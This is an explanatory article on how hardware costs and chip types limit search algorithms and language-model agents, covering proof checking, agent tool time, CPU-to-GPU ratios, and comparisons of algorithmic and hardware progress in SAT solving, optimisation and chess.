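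Cerebras and Groq make AI chips that keep their data in on-chip memory. The Cerebras WSE-3 is a single piece of silicon the size of a dinner plate, with 900,000 cores and 44 gigabytes of memory spread across them. Cerebras gives its total memory bandwidth as 21,000 TB/s, about 1,100 times that of a Rubin GPU. A core can read its own memory within a few clock cycles instead of hundreds. Each core also follows its own instructions, so there are no warps and no divergence.

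Each core has only about 48 kilobytes of memory, which limits a design that otherwise seems ideal for search. An N-Queens search needs 384 bytes and would fit easily. One GPAP-S job on a modest formula with 32,000 clauses needs 128 kilobytes, so the program would have to spread the formula over several cores.

For an industrial formula, a solver on the wafer could give every core a few clauses and send each new assignment to all of them. The grid is roughly 950 cores wide, and a message moves about one core per tick, so an assignment would take around a microsecond to get from the centre to the corners. In the sampling tests, one CPU core made a deduction every quarter of a microsecond. Each step in a long chain of deductions would therefore take about four times as long on the wafer, despite its high bandwidth. A formula that produced thousands of independent deductions at a time might run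 much faster there.

Groq's first chip has 230 megabytes of on-chip memory with a bandwidth of 80 TB/s. Its compiler schedules in advance what every part of the chip does on each clock cycle, which works well for a neural network because the steps are the same for every input. In a search, the next step depends on the data, so a fixed schedule would have to reserve time for every possibility.

Both chips also lack the FP64 arithmetic that branch and bound relies on, and neither has versions of the leading solvers. Price is another obstacle, as press reports have put a Cerebras system at $2 million to $3 million. The lower figure could buy about 134 Venice CPUs, with 34,000 cores in total, and these CPUs already run every major SAT solver and optimiser.

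### The hardware lottery

Some researchers suspect that classical search is losing ground for reasons unrelated to its merits. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) describes how a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks once lost out for this reason. Researchers had the main training method by the 1980s, but the networks became dominant only after 2012, when GPUs made large ones practical.

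Hooker expects specialised chips to make this worse, because pursuing other methods becomes more expensive when mainstream methods have their own chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) similarly argues that chips optimised for transformers could lock language-model research into transformers, although a shared platform also speeds up research by concentrating effort on what already works.

The usual reply is that both the hardware and the algorithm can change. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can influence hardware design and can write algorithms for upcoming hardware before it is widely available. Rewriting an algorithm is also far cheaper than designing a chip. A small team's salaries for a year come to perhaps $1 million, while a 7 nm design costs $50 million or more.

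Linear programming supports both sides. For decades the simplex and interior-point methods dominated on CPUs, and first-order methods were considered too inaccurate. Then H-PDLP, on one GPU, overtook the fastest CPU solvers on 16 cores. This suggests the older methods had been ahead partly because of the hardware, as Hooker would predict. But the change took only five years of work on PDLP and didn't require a new chip.

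The reply is harder to defend for SAT, because no GPU solver clearly beats CPUs at equal cost, perhaps partly because unit propagation is P-complete. The rewritten solvers are still new, though. *GaloisSAT* solved 174 of the 179 satisfiable competition formulas, nine more than Dai and colleagues solved with TurboSAT four months earlier using the same CPU solver, CaDiCaL.

CPU search has also been lucky with hardware. Watched literals and Stockfish's small network both depend on a CPU's large caches. Forty years of chip design for ordinary software produced processors that suited them, and their developers never had to pay for that work.

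## What hardware do language-model agents need when they search?

Language-model agents need accelerators to run the model and CPUs to test what it proposes. In a typical coding session, running the model takes most of the time. CPUs become the bottleneck when a single test takes minutes, or when the system has to check thousands of candidates before its next step.

An agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly and lets it use tools such as a compiler or a web search. When an agent searches, the model writes a candidate, such as code, a proof or a plan. An ordinary program then runs or checks it, and the result goes into the model's next prompt. This is the generate-and-test cycle of classical search, with a neural network as the generator. Compilers, test suites, proof checkers and solvers make many small, data-dependent decisions, so they mostly run on CPUs.

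### Searching for programs

AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, keeps a collection of programs and their scores. At each step it gives some of the higher-scoring programs to a language model, which writes a changed version. An evaluator runs and scores that version, and good versions become starting points for later changes. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), every evaluator has a fixed time budget, so total CPU time grows in proportion to the number of model calls.

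One test problem is to pack 26 circles into a square to maximise the sum of their radii. Checking a finished packing takes almost no time, since only 325 pairs of circles could overlap. The CPU time goes into running the candidate program, which may itself be a classical search that tries arrangements until it reaches its time limit.

*CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system of the same type. It beat AlphaEvolve's packing after about 900 calls to an open model, which cost about $6. With Google's Gemini 2.5 it needed about 400 calls and $35. That is 0.67 cents per call for the open model and 8.75 cents for Gemini. Testing a candidate costs more than proposing it if the test takes longer than

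break-even test time = cost per model call / price of a core-hour

If a CPU core rents for five cents an hour, the break-even is 8 minutes of core time for the open model and 105 minutes for Gemini.

Some tests take hours of core time. In *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (2026), an agent has to try 50 versions of an optimisation program. Each version solves 60 problems ten times, and each solve can take up to 0.03 × n × m seconds on one logical CPU, where n and m describe the problem's size. If n × m is 1,000, testing a version takes up to five core-hours and costs up to 25 cents. The agent may run 400 solves at once, so it would wait only about a minute. The solves are independent, so this kind of testing spreads over CPU cores almost perfectly.

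Better models also reduce the number of candidates. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, generated two million programs for one mathematical problem at a cost of $800 to $1,400, according to *The Little Scientist* (2026). That paper's own system reached a top-ranked result on a different problem with 2,100 model calls. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) examined 121 runs of four AlphaEvolve-style systems and found that a typical run of 100 rounds made about 134 model calls and produced about 100 programs. With so few candidates, CPUs limit the search only if each test is very slow.

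Testing a candidate can also require GPUs. In *Evolving Ensemble of Agents* (2026), each test trains a neural network, which typically takes 20 minutes on two A40 GPUs, so more CPU cores would hardly speed up that search.

### Checking proofs in Lean

Lean is a programming language for mathematical proofs. Its compiler accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so a language model can propose proofs freely and the compiler will reject any that are wrong.

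*Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (Milikic, Bamas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of proving that if 3/2/3 = x/10, then x = 5. The model first proves that 3/2/3 = 1/2 and then tries to substitute this into the equation. Lean reports that it can't find anything to replace, because by default it reads the first statement as whole-number division, where both sides are zero, while the equation is about real numbers. The error message identifies the line the model needs to repair.

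Most proofs use Mathlib, a large library of existing mathematics, and loading it can take longer than checking the proof. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026), loading takes tens of seconds, but a process that already has the library in memory checks a step in about 0.2 seconds. Keeping the library loaded saved about ten seconds per check in *Reviving DSP for Advanced Theorem Proving in the Era of Reasoning Models* (2025).

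The gain in throughput is smaller than those times suggest. *AXLE* (2026) found that reusing loaded Lean processes only about doubled throughput compared with starting a new one for every proof. The gain is probably this small because the computer keeps recently read files in memory, and because some proofs take much longer to check than others.

Rechecking the start of a proof for each possible next step wastes more time when a search tries many steps from the same point. *Keep the Proof State Live* (2026) avoids this by saving a snapshot of Lean's state and starting every attempt from there. This saves time in a similar way to restarting the simplex method from the parent node's solution in branch and bound.

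Even with the library loaded, checking proofs can delay the GPUs' work. Milikic and colleagues trained a prover with eight billion weights, rewarding it when Lean accepted its proofs. In each training step, the model wrote 1,024 candidates, and 64 Lean processes checked them with a limit of 60 seconds each. Checking took about 420 of the step's 1,050 seconds. By Amdahl's law, instant checking would make training 1.67 times as fast. Doubling the number of Lean processes would shorten each step by at most 20%.

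### Replacing the checker with a learned judge

Milikic and colleagues also trained neural networks to predict, on a GPU, whether Lean would accept a proof. The first network reads the proof and estimates the chance of acceptance. The system rejects proofs that score below 0.5. For the rest, a second network copies out the proof and adds the intermediate results and error messages it predicts Lean would produce. The system accepts a proof only if the second network predicts no errors.

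On 68,932 proofs from three public provers, the judge agreed with Lean 87.8% of the time. One H100 GPU judged 3.5 proofs per second, 4.2 times as many as 64 Lean processes on a 64-core machine. Actual rentals of an H100 averaged $2.74 an hour in October, so the judge is cheaper per verdict if a CPU core costs more than

2.74 / (4.2 × 64) ≈ $0.01 per hour

At five cents per core-hour, its equal-cost speedup is about 4.9. But about one verdict in eight is wrong, so Lean must still confirm any proof the search keeps.

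Training can tolerate some wrong verdicts. In the combined system, Lean and the judge start each batch at the same time. When the judge finishes, after about 90 seconds, the system keeps the verdicts Lean has already reached and uses the judge's predictions for the rest. This shortened each training step by about 31%. The resulting prover solved 62.2% of a standard set of competition problems in one attempt, compared with 62.4% for a prover trained with Lean alone. With 32 attempts per problem, it solved 72.4% and the other prover 71.3%.

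Limiting Lean to 13 seconds per proof also cut checking to 90 seconds, but the resulting prover did worse on both measures. Short limits cause some correct proofs to count as failures. When Milikic and colleagues rechecked proofs that had run out of time, 58% of those that Lean could then settle were valid.

A judge can also rank proofs for Lean to check. On a harder set of problems, checking only the top-ranked candidate from each group found a valid proof in 57% of the groups that contained one, compared with 48% for a random choice. This gain is modest for running two neural networks, and is worthwhile only if Lean checks are slow.

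*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a way for an agent to improve its own code without testing the intermediate versions. Competing test-driven methods need about 800 evaluations per search. Each evaluation can involve many model calls as well as running tests, so skipping these evaluations saves both GPU and CPU time.

### The search for high-rank elliptic curves

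An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + x + 1. Its rank is the number of independent points with rational coordinates needed to generate infinitely many others. Nobody knows whether the rank has an upper limit, so mathematicians look for curves with record-high ranks.

A classical search starts with a family of curves known to have fairly high rank and looks for exceptional members. Finding points directly is slow, so the program first gives each curve a score that is quick to compute. For the prime 5, for example, it counts the solutions when only remainders after division by 5 matter. The curve above has eight, while the average is about five. Curves with more solutions than average for many primes tend to have high rank. These counts are independent and need little memory, so they should suit GPUs about as well as counting queens does. The program then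 looks for points on the best-scoring curves.

In 2024 the record rose to a rank of at least 29, after standing at 28 for 18 years. In August 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the cryptographer Ava Howell found curves of rank at least 30 and 31 within days. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* that they used an internal version of Anthropic's model Claude and a relatively simple prompt, though both already knew the field well. By mid-October, Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li had a curve of rank at least 32. *Rank ≥ 32* (2026) lists the curve and its 32 points.

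An ordinary laptop can check such a record quickly. A program puts each point into the equation and calculates one determinant, which is non-zero if the points are independent. Nearly all the computing therefore goes into finding the curve.

Neither Bischoff's article nor the record listing gives the hardware or the amount of computing used, so it is unclear whether Claude mainly improved the search method or mainly made an existing one quicker to set up and run. If it mainly improved the method, we can learn little about hardware from the record. Otherwise, the record might have depended on how many machines were available.

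### Where coding agents spend their time

The largest measurement of coding agents covers 13.5 million sessions of GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, from one week in June 2026. In *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that the language model took 85.4% of the time and tools took 4.7%. The median model call lasted 5.3 seconds and the median tool call 0.17 seconds, because most tool calls only read or search files.

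However, a few tool calls take very long. The average was 16.7 seconds, a hundred times the median, and software builds averaged 78 seconds. An average turn, meaning everything the agent does in response to one user message, had 7.6 tool calls and lasted 396 seconds. Tools therefore took about

7.6 × 16.7 / 396 ≈ 32%

of the total time across all turns. The 4.7% probably describes a typical session, while the 32% also reflects the rare sessions with very long builds and commands. Some of those commands had stalled, so the time doesn't all represent CPU work. Agents can't hide much of it either, because 92% of tool time passed while no model call was running.

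*Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (Raj, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger tool shares. The researchers are from Georgia Tech and Intel, which sells CPUs, and they used models with at most 32 billion weights, which respond faster than the largest ones. The table compares their results with Copilot's.

| Workload | Share of time in tools |
|---|---|
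| Copilot, as reported by Liu and colleagues | 4.7% |
| Copilot, total tool time over total turn time | About 32% |
| Coding agent, slower GPU | 25% to 38% |
| Coding agent, faster GPU | Up to 65% |
| Chemistry agent, large molecules | 85% to 88% |
| Answering questions from a large document collection | 81% to 89% |

The two rows for the coding agent show why CPUs may matter more in future. If tools take 38% of the time and the model becomes three times as fast, the tools' share rises to 65%, even though the tools run at the same speed. GPUs have been improving faster than CPU cores, so tools will take a growing share of the time unless agents switch to larger models or generate more text per step.

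Some tools can move from the CPU to a GPU. The program in the last row compares each question with every document in the collection, and this kind of scan benefits from a GPU's memory bandwidth if the data fit in the GPU's memory. *Agentic CPU-GPU Scheduling for Heterogeneous AI Workloads* (2026) reports that 11 of the 19 tools it timed ran more than five times as fast on a GPU, but many of the 19 are neural networks, such as speech recognisers. Document parsers and log analysers gain nothing from a GPU, and compilers do the same kind of branching, sequential work.

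### Bursts, idle chips and energy

Researchers at Microsoft Azure and the University of Texas at Austin studied data from Azure and ran experiments on agents. Network World's *Agentic AI could force a rethink of enterprise AI server design* (2026) reports that one of their workloads made 580 model calls and 552 tool calls, so the work switched between GPU and CPU hundreds of times. The CPUs did little for long periods, then became very busy when tools ran. Some GPUs were fully loaded while others were idle. Either kind of chip could briefly become the bottleneck, although both had spare capacity on average.

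To address this, the team designed a server called Agora, which lets agents share a pool of CPU cores and gives idle cores other work. It also puts more agents on each GPU and loads the next agent's data in advance. In the team's tests, Agora increased CPU use by about 30%, freed roughly a third of the GPUs and raised the rate of text generation by 82%. These results suggest that better scheduling can substantially reduce the need for extra hardware.

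Sanchit Vir Gogia, an outside analyst quoted in the same article, said tools took at least as long as the model in more than 27% of requests. That is compatible with the Copilot data, where tools take little time in most sessions but a lot in a minority of them.

Too few CPU cores can also slow down the GPU, because the CPU starts the GPU's programs and prepares its input. *Ready Cohorts* (2026) cites measurements in which adding CPU cores was sometimes an economical solution. It also argues against dedicating a GPU to controlling agents, since its experiments don't show that the GPU would do enough work to justify its cost.

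*Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) found that an agent used 2,989 kilojoules, or 0.83 kilowatt-hours, to complete one software task. The GPUs drew 55% to 59% of the power, and the CPUs, memory and other parts drew the rest. The split was much the same when the machine solved maths problems or served a steady stream of requests. Most of the non-GPU energy therefore comes from how the server was built, with two 330-watt CPUs beside two 600-watt GPUs, and not from testing code.

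Batching made a much bigger difference. The single agent used 63 times as much energy per token (a fragment of text) as a server handling 16 requests per second. Some of that gap comes from time spent running tools and from reprocessing a growing conversation, but running one agent at a time leaves most of a GPU's capacity unused.

Failed tool calls waste GPU time too. In the Copilot data, 9% of turns fell into loops of failures and retries, with a median of 36 model calls. In ServeTheHome's tests, models had to log in to a server and run commands, and a quarter of the runs went into a loop to repair simple formatting errors in the commands. A small conventional program that formats the commands correctly would avoid those extra calls, which can save much more GPU work than the program adds in CPU work.

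### How many CPU cores does each GPU need?

Intel's results showed that demand for server CPUs rose sharply in 2026. Stokel-Walker (2026) also attributes the rise to agents in *Demand for data center CPUs has surged, and AI agents are responsible*. According to Quartz (2026), the usual design in recent years had one CPU for every four to eight GPUs. NVIDIA's Rubin rack has one for every two, or 44 CPU cores per GPU.

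The chip companies' advice tends to match what they sell. AMD, whose largest CPU has 256 cores, says agents need more cores than the 16- and 32-core chips that many customers still buy. NVIDIA, whose Vera CPU has 88 cores, stresses the speed of each core. Arm, which licenses CPU designs, argues that more of the work now happens outside the neural network. According to SoftwareSeni, Arm expects data centres to need 120 million CPU cores per gigawatt of power, up from 30 million.

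Arm's figure of 120 million cores would be a large increase from 30 million. The two AMD chips in the chess championship's CPU machine use 720 watts for 256 cores, or 2.8 watts per core. At that rate, 120 million cores would use about 340 megawatts, a third of the gigawatt, compared with 84 megawatts for 30 million.

A rough formula shows why estimates vary so much:

CPU cores per GPU = agents per GPU × cores per agent × share of time that tools run

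*Beyond Energy* (2026) gave each agent 1.5 logical cores and 12 gigabytes of memory, based on what agents had used in practice. (A core that runs two threads counts as two logical cores.) Suppose one GPU serves 200 agents at a time. If every agent reserves its cores permanently, the GPU needs 300 logical cores to support it. If the agents share cores, it needs 96 when tools run 32% of the time and 14 when they run 4.7% of the time.

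Real systems need more than these averages because demand comes in bursts. *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) found that agents mostly read files early in a task and run programs later. Total demand is therefore steadier when agents start at different times, but a training run that generates all its candidates together, as in the Lean experiment, has to test them all at once. Copilot's traffic also rises to between four and five times its baseline during the day, and sharing cores among agents can't remove that peak.

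Memory may run out before CPU cores do. The 512 threads of a Venice chip are enough for 341 agents at 1.5 logical cores each, even if the agents don't share cores. At 12 gigabytes each, those agents would need 4.1 terabytes of memory. While an agent waits for the model or the user, other agents can use its cores, but its files and running programs usually stay in memory.

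## How much progress does cheaper computing buy in search?

Search improves less than the fall in the price of computing suggests, because the work usually grows exponentially with the size of the problem. If computing became 100 times cheaper, a chess program could look only two or three moves further ahead for the same money. Better algorithms have contributed roughly as much as better hardware in most of the families researchers have studied, but the split depends heavily on how they measure it.

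### Converting a speedup into steps

A step is whatever makes the problem one size larger, such as one more bit in a secret key or one more move of look-ahead in chess. If each step multiplies the work by b, a search of d steps takes b^d units of work. A machine that is S times as fast can then afford

extra steps = log S / log b

When searching for a key, b is 2, because each extra bit doubles the number of keys to test. For chess, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) cites a 1991 estimate by David Levy and Monty Newborn that a program needs six times the speed to look one move further ahead. The table applies the formula to a hundredfold speedup and to the ten-year gains per dollar for matrix arithmetic and GPU memory bandwidth.

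| Speedup | Extra steps if b = 2 | Extra steps if b = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 100× | 6.6 | 2.6 |
| 24× (FP16 matrix arithmetic, ten years) | 4.6 | 1.8 |
| 1.7× (GPU memory bandwidth, ten years) | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Even with a branching factor b of 2, ten years of falling bandwidth prices would not let a search limited by memory bandwidth go one full step deeper on the same budget.

The formula applies only where the work grows exponentially. Breadth-first search takes time roughly proportional to the number of links in the graph, so a computer 24 times as fast could search a graph 24 times as large in the same time. A program that draws random solutions would draw 24 times as many.

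### Why better pruning can beat faster hardware

Pruning lowers the effective branching factor, b, and a small reduction in b can deepen a search more than decades of hardware progress. In chess, alpha-beta search with perfect move ordering roughly doubles the depth a program can reach with the same amount of computing. With 30 moves per position and no pruning, looking 12 moves ahead instead of six would take 729 million times as much computing.

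Alpha-beta was a one-time improvement, and real programs don't get its full benefit because they order moves imperfectly. But smaller improvements work in the same way. If a new rule lowers the effective branching factor from 6 to 5, it divides the work of a depth-d search by (6/5)^d, which is about 9 at depth 12 and 38 at depth 20. The speedup therefore grows with depth, and faster hardware makes deeper searches practical.

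Better pruning often takes extra work at each node. Suppose an old method takes 6^d units of work and a new one takes 1,000 × 3^d.

| Units of work the machine can do | Depth with the old method | Depth with the new method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| 1 trillion | 15.4 | 18.9 |

On the small machine, the new method would need 4.8 times as much computing to match the old one, but on the large machine, the old method would need about 480 times as much to match the new one. Experiments comparing old and new programs can therefore give opposite results on different hardware.

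### Linear and integer programming, 2001 to 2020

Mathematical optimisation gives the clearest separation of hardware gains from algorithmic gains. *Progress in mathematical programming solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) estimated that hardware became about 20 times faster over the period. Algorithms became about nine times faster for linear programs and 50 times faster for integer programs, so the total speedups were about 180 and 1,000 times. According to ZIB, the Berlin institute behind the study, the researchers compared the best solvers of 2020 with a "virtual best" solver for 2001, meaning the fastest program then available for each problem.

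The speedups behind these averages vary greatly between problems. Koch and colleagues also think that the averages considerably underestimate the progress in algorithms, because the new solvers finish in seconds many problems that the old ones can't solve in any reasonable time, and a speedup can't be calculated without a solving time for the old solver.

Other estimates are much higher. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a 780,000-fold speedup for integer programming between 1991 and 2015 from algorithms alone. That is 76% a year, compared with about 23% a year for the 50-fold gain. The two estimates cover different periods, and the larger one combines the gains of successive versions, while Koch and colleagues compared the start and end of their period directly. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts the combined gain from hardware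 and algorithms since the early 2000s at between a thousandfold and a millionfold.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) discusses a benchmark that ran 21 years of commercial solver releases on fixed hardware. The solvers improved steadily and faster than Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The head of the solver company Gurobi designed the benchmark and had an incentive to show fast progress. But the benchmark's time limit made the early solvers look better than they were, because a program that would have needed a year was counted as taking only the time allowed.

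### New SAT solvers on a 1999 computer

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, tested whether new solvers on an old computer would beat old solvers on a new one. The old computer was a 1999 PC with a 467 MHz Pentium III, and the new one was a 2019 machine with Intel Xeon processors. Each solver ran on a single thread, with 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 formulas.

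| Solver | Formulas solved on the 1999 machine | Formulas solved on the 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSAT (2019) | 77 | 195 |

The new solvers each solved an average of 94 formulas on the old machine, while the old solvers averaged 80 on the new machine. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms have mattered at least as much as hardware. But the two groups tied at 124 when counting every formula that at least one solver in the group could solve.

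The table also shows that the question has no single answer, because the gain from a new machine depends on which solvers it runs. The old solvers on the old machine solved an average of 53 formulas. Changing only the machine added 27, and changing only the solvers added 41. Changing both added 138, about twice the sum of the separate gains. The machine therefore accounts for 27 of the 138 extra formulas if it is upgraded first and 97 if the solvers are upgraded first, with the solvers accounting for the remaining 111 or 41.

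Developers probably create some of this combined effect by tuning solvers for the computers they own. MapleSAT, which won the 2019 SAT Race, solved the most formulas on the 2019 machine but the fewest of the three new solvers on the 1999 machine. Fichte and colleagues had no firm explanation, but they suspected that its data structures, its rules for learning and restarting, and tuning for modern hardware contributed.

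Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023), in *The SAT Museum*, reject the experiment because some of the answers were wrong. For example, zChaff reported within 0.1 seconds that one formula had a solution, although it has none. They found at least nine conflicting answers among the old solvers on the new machine, and argue that correcting them would make the new solvers look much better. These errors make the exact numbers in the table unreliable, but the corrections would strengthen the case for algorithms.

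### Is the best SAT solver only twice as good as in 2006?

*GaloisSAT* reports that the 2025 SAT Competition winner is only about twice as good as the 2006 winner, MiniSat, on the competition's PAR-2 score, which counts each unsolved formula as 10,000 seconds. The paper presents this as evidence of slow progress but doesn't give the scores behind the ratio.

PAR-2 can't show a very large improvement on hard formulas. Suppose an old solver finishes six of ten formulas in ten seconds each and times out on the rest, for a score of 4,006 seconds. A new solver that finishes eight in ten seconds each scores 2,008, so it looks twice as good. The ratio would be the same whether the old solver needed two hours or a million years for the two extra formulas.

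The scale also has a ceiling of 10,000, the score of a program that solves nothing. In the GaloisSAT tests, the modern solver Kissat averaged 1,471 seconds on formulas with a solution and 2,684 on those without one, so the worst possible score is only 6.8 times Kissat's on the first group and 3.7 times on the second. A factor of two is therefore a large difference on this scale.

Biere and colleagues repaired the code of 24 solvers from 1992 to 2022, most of them competition winners, and ran them all on the same type of 2016 processor. They tested the solvers on 2,000 problems from six competitions, the earliest in 2002. Recent solvers generally solved more problems than old ones in every competition's set, including the 2002 set, so it is unlikely that they did better only because developers had tuned them on recent problems.

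The SAT Museum was partly a reply to Karem Sakallah and João Marques-Silva, the inventors of clause learning, who had said that SAT solving had seen no major breakthrough in nearly two decades. Biere and colleagues acknowledge an interest in the result, since they all enter or organise the competition. Their data show slow improvement in most years and a jump every three to five years. One jump came around 2006, when solvers began to simplify formulas before searching. This pattern is compatible with there having been no single advance as important as clause learning.

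Grace measured running times instead, using 189 industrial and handcrafted formulas that appeared in two consecutive competitions out of those held in 2007, 2009 and 2011, and that at least one solver could finish. The best time for each formula fell by an average of 19% a year, but the rate depended on how hard the formula was at first.

| Best time in the earlier competition | Average fall in time per year | Speedup if the rate held for 19 years |
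|---|---|---|
| Under 1 second | 9% | 6× |
| 1 to 100 seconds | 14% | 18× |
| Over 100 seconds | 24% | 180× |

The last column is only an illustration, because a four-year trend is a weak basis for a 19-year estimate. But lower values of b would produce this pattern, since they save more on larger searches. Chance may also explain part of it, because a formula that took unusually long in one competition would tend to take less time in the next even if the solvers hadn't improved. Grace's summary gives a more cautious range of 5% to 15% a year, depending on the type of problem.

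Problems that researchers pick afterwards to illustrate progress show much larger speedups. In one set of records that Marques-Silva collected, the time to solve a single formula fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.11 seconds in 1996, a speedup of about 16,000 times. Another formula in the same set was still unsolved after 3,000 seconds in 2001.

### Computing power and chess ratings

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected the ratings and computing power of chess programs from 1957 to 2019. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points in chess and 246 in Go. Strength therefore rose linearly as computing power grew exponentially.

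The steps formula gives nearly the same number. If b is 6, a tenfold speedup adds about 1.3 moves of look-ahead. In the 1970s, Ken Thompson made versions of his program Belle play each other at different depths and found that each extra move of depth added about 200 points, which implies about 257 points for a tenfold speedup. The gain per move shrank once the program's rating passed 2,000, so the linear trend doesn't continue indefinitely.

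Variation in computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in chess ratings, and Thompson, Ge and Manso attribute only the other 12% to things such as better algorithms. The programs' computing power grew by 38% a year, which at 242 points per tenfold increase would account for about 34 of the 37.6 points gained each year, leaving fewer than four for better algorithms. This almost certainly overstates hardware's contribution, because algorithms and hardware improved together over the whole period, and fitting a line to ratings and computing power can't separate their effects.

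Tests on equal hardware show much faster progress in software. Grace cites a rating list on which the best program of 2013 was 256 points ahead of the best program of 2006 with the same number of processors. The gain averages about 37 points a year, although nearly all of it came in one jump. Grace attributes roughly half of the improvement in chess over four decades to hardware, with a large margin of error. Across all six areas in the study, which also include Go, factoring and machine learning, gains from algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware.

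### Modern chess programs on old computers

Another way to separate the two is to ask how early a modern program could have beaten the world champion. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), a forum contributor called hippke tested this with Stockfish 8, a 2016 version without a neural network. A hardware overhang exists when computers are already fast enough for a task but nobody has found a good enough algorithm.

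Stockfish played 10,000 matches against older programs and against versions of itself that were limited to searching fewer positions, to imitate a slower computer. By this estimate, Stockfish 8 would have reached Garry Kasparov's rating of 2,850 on a 100 MHz Intel 486, a desktop chip that came out in 1994, three years before Deep Blue beat him. The overhang was at most slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power.

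The experiment didn't run on a real 486. It also gave Stockfish a gigabyte of memory, which was almost unheard of at the time, though hippke thinks this makes little difference. The modern program's advantage shrank on even slower machines. Leela did worse than Stockfish on slow processors, needing about twice as much computing to reach a rating of 3,000 on a 1990s Pentium.

The opposite experiment is to run an old program on a new computer. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), hippke first tried Rebel 6, a strong program from the 1990s. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, so the gap could not be measured, much as when a SAT solver times out. hippke then compared Stockfish 3 from 2013 with Stockfish 13 from 2021 and found that the older version needed 32 times as much computing to play equally well. Over the same eight years, a good desktop processor became eight times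 as fast.

Stockfish 3 gained 189 Elo points from that eightfold speedup. This was half of the 379-point gap between the two versions on a rating list that includes many programs, but only 30% of the 631-point gap that Stockfish's developers measured by playing its versions against each other. Games between versions of the same program exaggerate the difference in strength, so hardware's share of the gap depends on which opponents the rating includes. All of hippke's games lasted 30 seconds or less, and longer games might give a different result.

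The number of extra steps depends on the logarithm of the speedup, so logarithms are also a sensible way to divide the credit. The table shows this division for the studies that measured both speedups.

| Search | Speedup from hardware | Speedup from algorithms | Algorithms' share of the extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming, 2001 to 2020 | 20× | 9× | 42% |
| Integer programming, 2001 to 2020 | 20× | 50× | 57% |
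| Chess (Stockfish), 2013 to 2021 | 8× | 32× | 63% |

### Programs that fit the computers of their time

These shares still mix two kinds of software progress, as the AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021). Some improvements would have helped on any machine. Others, like the hypothetical method with 1,000 times the overhead, help only when the machine is fast enough.

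Christiano proposed two matches to tell them apart. The first runs the old program on a computer of its time and measures how little computing the new program needs to beat it. This result reflects improvements that would have been useful all along. The second runs the new program on a modern computer and measures how much computing the old one needs to catch up. This result also reflects adaptation to bigger computers. If the new program needs a hundredth of the computing in the first match, but the old one needs 10,000 times as much in the second, then most of the apparent progress depends on fast hardware.

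The two experiments by hippke resemble these matches but use different programs and periods, so subtracting one result from the other wouldn't isolate the effect of adaptation. The best evidence that adaptation matters is that Stockfish's advantage shrinks on very slow machines and that MapleSAT did poorly on the 1999 PC.

Christiano also warned against counting knowledge that came from large computers as if it were a better algorithm. Stockfish 13 has a trained network and Stockfish 3 doesn't, so part of the 32-fold gain came from computing that the developers did before the match.

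### Sutton's bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that AI researchers repeatedly make the mistake of building human knowledge into their programs. This helps at first, but general methods that can use more computing eventually overtake those programs. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving as computing grows, and used Deep Blue's victory through deep search as an example.

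Algorithms made integer programming 50 times faster, while hardware made it 20 times faster. In chess, the 2013 version of Stockfish would need 32 times as much computing to match the 2021 version. The strong version of Sutton's view, as hippke describes it in the 2020 post on hardware overhang, is therefore wrong for search. It holds that more computing has helped by orders of magnitude, while clever algorithms have helped by a factor of two or less.

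Sutton's broader argument holds up better, because he objected to relying on human knowledge about particular subjects, and many of the best improvements in search are general methods. Clause learning works on formulas from any field, and alpha-beta works in any two-player game of this kind. These methods also make extra computing more useful, because each further speedup adds more steps when b is lower.

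However, search has improved with computing only as the formula describes, by a constant amount each time the budget is multiplied by a given factor. The gain also depends on the kind of computing, because most searches benefit from cheap matrix arithmetic only with the help of a neural network, as in Leela and Stockfish, while learning can use it directly.

### A procedure for forecasters

Forecasting how much a search will improve involves finding out what limits it, choosing the matching price trend, converting the speedup into steps, and then allowing for changes to the algorithm. Suppose a chip company uses a SAT solver to check that a design can't fail within a certain number of clock cycles. Checking 20 cycles takes one hour, and checking 30 takes 14 hours.

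1. **Classify the bottleneck.** Measure where the time goes on problems of the size that matters. Here, one long chain of decisions takes most of the time, so the search depends on the speed of a single CPU core.
2. **Choose the matching trend.** Core speed is likely to rise 1.4-fold to 2.2-fold in ten years. If the solver spends most of its time waiting for memory, the 1.2-fold trend in latency is a better guide. A larger budget counts as a speedup only if the search can use the extra hardware, and a single chain can't.
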